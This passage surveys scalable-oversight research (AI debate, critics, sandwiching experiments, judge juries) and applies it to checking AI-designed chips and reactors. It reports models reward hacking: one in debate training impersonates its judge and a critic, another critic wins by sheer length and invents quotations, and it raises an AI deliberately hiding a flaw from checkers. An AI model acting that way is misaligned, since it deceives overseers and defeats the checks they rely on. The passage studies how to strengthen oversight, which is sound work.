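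A debate can reduce a huge calculation to a small one for the judge. Suppose Alice says what a simulated 3 GHz chip's memory will contain after one second, which is 3 billion clock cycles. She must also state its contents at the halfway point. If her final answer is wrong, at least one half contains an error, and Bob, the opposing debater, says which. Alice then gives the memory's contents at the midpoint of that half, and they continue. The debaters still need to run the whole simulation, but after 32 halvings they disagree about a single cycle, which the judge can check directly.

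This works only if the simulation gives the same result every time, and it settles only what the simulated circuit does. If the design has a flaw that lowers the yield, as Nvidia's Blackwell chip did, the factory will produce too many bad chips even if Alice and Bob agree on every cycle.

Later theory reduced the work further. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates in which the honest side needs only a feasible amount of computing, and the judge consults an outside source of truth a fixed number of times, however long the calculation is. That source is usually human judgement, but it can include a camera or a sensor, so the theory allows for laboratory measurements. The debaters must use reasoning that careful people could check in full, given enough time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) also concludes that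 a judge needs to inspect very little of the transcript.

A dishonest Alice might still give an argument so complicated that Bob can't find the false step. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Bob then checks steps at random. The paper's example is a claim that counts as true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Suppose Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of Alice's 66 are wrong, and Bob has about a one in four chance of picking one of them. If Alice says that only 50 do, one wrong paper is enough to overturn the claim, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The rules therefore let Bob win by showing that Alice's argument depends too heavily on single pieces of evidence.

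Many designs depend heavily on single pieces. If a chip needs all 1,000 of its blocks to work and one is faulty, a random pick finds it one time in 1,000. Under a strict limit, an honest Alice could lose the debate about a good chip. Spare capacity makes the claim easier to check. Suppose a chip has 64 cores and needs only 60, and Alice says all 64 work. If the chip has too few working cores, at least five cores are bad, and a random pick finds a bad one about 8% of the time.

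Li and colleagues prove that no debate can do substantially better if human judgement is a black box, meaning that the debate can use people's verdicts but not how they reach them. A mathematical proof like the one for the Pentium's division table avoids this limit because it uses the circuit's structure.

Experiments with human judges are modestly encouraging. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about little-known science and technology. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while questioning a single AI adviser changed it from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance. The debate percentages are consistent with 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 judges, and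 with a sample that size, 57.6% isn't clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

Results for AI judges were less consistent. When no belief had been planted, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

Debate can also serve as a training method. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on maths problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to persuade the judge with comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. These comments appeared in almost all of its answers by 60% of the way through training, and its accuracy fell. With a critic, its accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level as training continued. The peak was 72.6% without a critic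 and 77.3% with training on the correct answers.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at great length. When the team weakened the judge further, the critic invented quotations. Kenton and colleagues don't yet know whether the benefits carry over to tasks without checkable answers.

Judging a chip or a reactor by debate would require giving both sides the same simulators and records, and preventing either side from altering the results. The dispute would also have to end in something the judge can check, such as one clock cycle, a figure in a datasheet or the load on a nut. The Hyatt connection would have suited a debate well, because one debater would only have had to point out that the nut now carried two walkways.

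### AI critics

A critic can also help without a full debate, by pointing out possible faults for a judge to check. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that Saunders and colleagues (2022) and McAleese and colleagues (2024) found that AI critiques help people find flaws in summaries and code, though critics sometimes invent problems. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models were better critics but produced work that was harder to criticise, so progress in AI doesn't automatically make checking easier.

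Elasky and colleagues tested critics on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, using five pairs of models in which a weaker model judged a stronger one's answers. In three pairs, adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. The share of wrong answers the judge accepted in these pairs fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. The critic made no clear difference in the other two pairs. A single critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable.

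In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's points. In the other two, the judge tended to accept the critic's opinion as evidence and checked less than before. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a company could easily test both conditions on old designs with known faults.

A weak critic can still be useful. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) reports that critiques from a weaker model improved a stronger model's work, even when they gave only a general direction, as long as they weren't misleading.

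A misleading critic can harm a long search for the best design. In *The Critic Can Hurt* (2026), searches that kept their best result so far could tolerate a critic's random errors, but not errors that were always in the same direction. For example, a critic that rejects brackets at random wastes some simulations, but one that always rejects thin walls may keep the search from finding the best bracket. The paper recommends comparing the search with and without the critic, at the intended budget, before trusting it.

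Even an excellent critic mostly confirms that a design has faults. If it reports ten real ones and the engineers fix them all, they still don't know whether any others remain.

### When nobody has recorded the deciding fact

Irving and colleagues pointed out that two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. Before the explosion at T2 Laboratories, the temperature at which the sodium began to react violently with the solvent was similarly hidden. The owner's tests had stopped just short of it, and the literature didn't mention the hazard, so two debaters could have read every available page and agreed that the process was safe.

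A critic could still have noticed that the fact was missing. T2's records showed the highest temperature in the tests, and its drawings showed a cooling system with no backup. From these, a critic could have asked what would happen if the cooling failed, and recommended heating a small sealed sample to find out. Recommending a test like this is the most useful thing a critic can do when the documents it can read don't contain the answer.

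Knowing which missing fact matters is much harder than listing missing facts. Nobody has measured most of what could be measured about a new reactor, so a critic that lists 500 unmeasured properties leaves the engineer to work out which ones matter. The experiments by Carro, Kenton, Elasky and their colleagues don't show how well AI critics can pick out the important ones, because a model could already know or work out the answers to the questions used. A fairer test would be to hide a measurement from the critic and check whether it asks for the right experiment.

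### Non-experts supervising AI

Another kind of experiment is called sandwiching because the AI's ability lies between those of two groups of people. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues tested it in 2022. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes a non-expert who knows what they want but can't do the task or check it unaided, a capable model that may not do what the non-expert wants, and an expert who can reliably evaluate the result. Researchers give the non-expert a method of supervision and measure how close the outcome comes to what expert supervision would achieve. In the 2026 paper, a non-expert supervises a model as it writes software requirements.

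The study by Carro and colleagues is similar, since its judges weren't experts and the team knew the right answers. Its judges scored 57.6% after a debate, still far below expert performance. The gap may also widen as AI improves. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) used four games to model how the chance of successful oversight depends on the difference in ability between overseer and AI. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, debate did best for a given difference, but success fell in every game as the overseen system became stronger.

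For chips, the final score has to come from testing the hardware rather than from experts, because most chips that pass expert review still need a respin. A reasonable experiment would ask non-experts with AI help to approve or reject circuits, then run every circuit on an FPGA, including the rejected ones. Testing a reactor design would require a pilot plant, so researchers could afford only a handful of cases.

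Experts in a narrow field can also contribute without judging the whole design. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses specialists who can say only that one option is wrong. Suppose each question has one right option and three wrong ones, and a specialist rules out one of the wrong ones at random. If the AI chose the ruled-out option in 10% of cases, it is wrong about 30% of the time. Similarly, a heat specialist could reject a chip's cooling without knowing whether the chip's logic is right. But real designs don't come with a fixed set of options, and all the specialists may miss a fault that lies between their fields.

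Most of these methods are still experimental. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production. Li and colleagues cite what may be the closest example, large-scale training in which one model criticises a mathematical proof and another criticises the critique.

### Habits worth borrowing from engineers

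Engineers usually combine checkers that make different mistakes, but several AI judges may make the same ones. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median verdict of three language models repeated 82 of 83 confident errors by a specialised judging model. Some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer key, but the juries of language models also didn't clearly beat the best single judge. Mixing models can still help. In the study by Carro and colleagues, discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels of different models from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of panels of seven copies of one model fell from 50.9% to 48.1%.

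A team can plant faults and count how many two checkers both miss. Suppose each checker misses 10 of 100. If their errors are independent, about one fault should get past both. If nine do, the second checker catches only one of the ten faults the first missed. The most promising pairs probably use different evidence as well as different software, such as a language model and a measurement.

Human reviewers should also write down their verdicts before they meet. When Carro and colleagues combined people's separate votes, weighted by confidence, the groups were right 45.8% of the time before a debate and 65.3% after it. Talking with each other after a debate barely changed people's accuracy, which stayed at 62–63%.

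Withholding some checks from the generator is also worth copying. Kenton and colleagues kept the correct answers out of the debate training and used them only to measure progress. Without those answers, they would have seen only that the judge's scores rose in the runs without a critic, and might have concluded that training was going well. But once a team uses a hidden check's results to guide repairs, it needs a new hidden check.

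A team that can run only a few physical tests should use some of them on designs where its checkers disagree, to learn which checker was wrong. It should also test some designs that every checker passed, because otherwise it won't find the faults they all miss. Suppose two checkers both pass 900 designs, and 2% of those are faulty. Building 20 of the 900 at random gives a 33% chance of finding at least one faulty design, and raising that chance to 95% means building about 150. That may be affordable for FPGA designs or printed brackets. A company that builds only one plant can't sample this way, but it can test a few of the assumptions that nobody disputes.

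Those calculations need figures for how many faults escape, which teams can get only by keeping records. A useful entry would include the model's version, the number of attempts and every check the faulty design had passed. Teams also need to investigate the causes of the faults they record. T2 knew that several early batches had overheated but never isolated the cause. When Itoh and Kadomoto's agents found a slowdown on their FPGA board, they had to return to simulation to explain it.

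A small first use limits the damage from faults the checks missed, but it can also hide a serious fault. T2's one-litre vessel lost heat so easily that it never needed cooling, and the modules in Mohammed's processors worked until the agent joined them. A company that lets an AI design one module should therefore increase the size of the AI's tasks in steps, and at each step test under conditions worse than it expects in normal use.

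### Where the comparison breaks

If an ultrasonic scan finds 90% of cracked welds this year, it should find about 90% next year, as long as the factory welds the same way. But a checker's past error rate may not hold for an AI model trained against it, because the model may change in response to the check. The model in Kenton and colleagues' experiment did so when it began impersonating its judge. An AI might even hide a flaw deliberately, in which case a checker's record on accidental faults would overstate the protection it gives.

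Some evidence points the other way. Kenton and colleagues instructed a model to give wrong answers, but training taught it to ignore the instruction because solving the problems correctly was an easier way to win. They call this a relatively mild test, and it doesn't show what would happen with a model that had learned to mislead people in earlier training.

People also eventually find out whether a built object works, even if a connection in a chip takes years to wear out. With much advice, they never find out whether it was right. If an AI recommends building a plant in one country instead of another, the company sees how that plant performs but never learns how the other would have done. A debate about the advice could produce a clear winner without anyone learning whether the judge was right. Nobody could then record the escaped faults or work out which checker to trust, so most of the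 habits above would lose their value.

Where results do come back, engineers have had decades to learn from them. Chip factories print test patterns to see which shapes fail, and RAND could compare 44 plants. AI companies, however, replace their models within months, so a record of one model's faults may be out of date before it is long enough to use. Engineers' existing rules may also be poorly suited to AI's mistakes. Schweidtmann's design checks, for example, failed to identify most of the planted faults that an AI wrote without seeing the rules. Until comparable records exist for AI-made designs, passing such checks is a weaker reason to skip a physical test than it would be for a familiar design by an experienced engineer.
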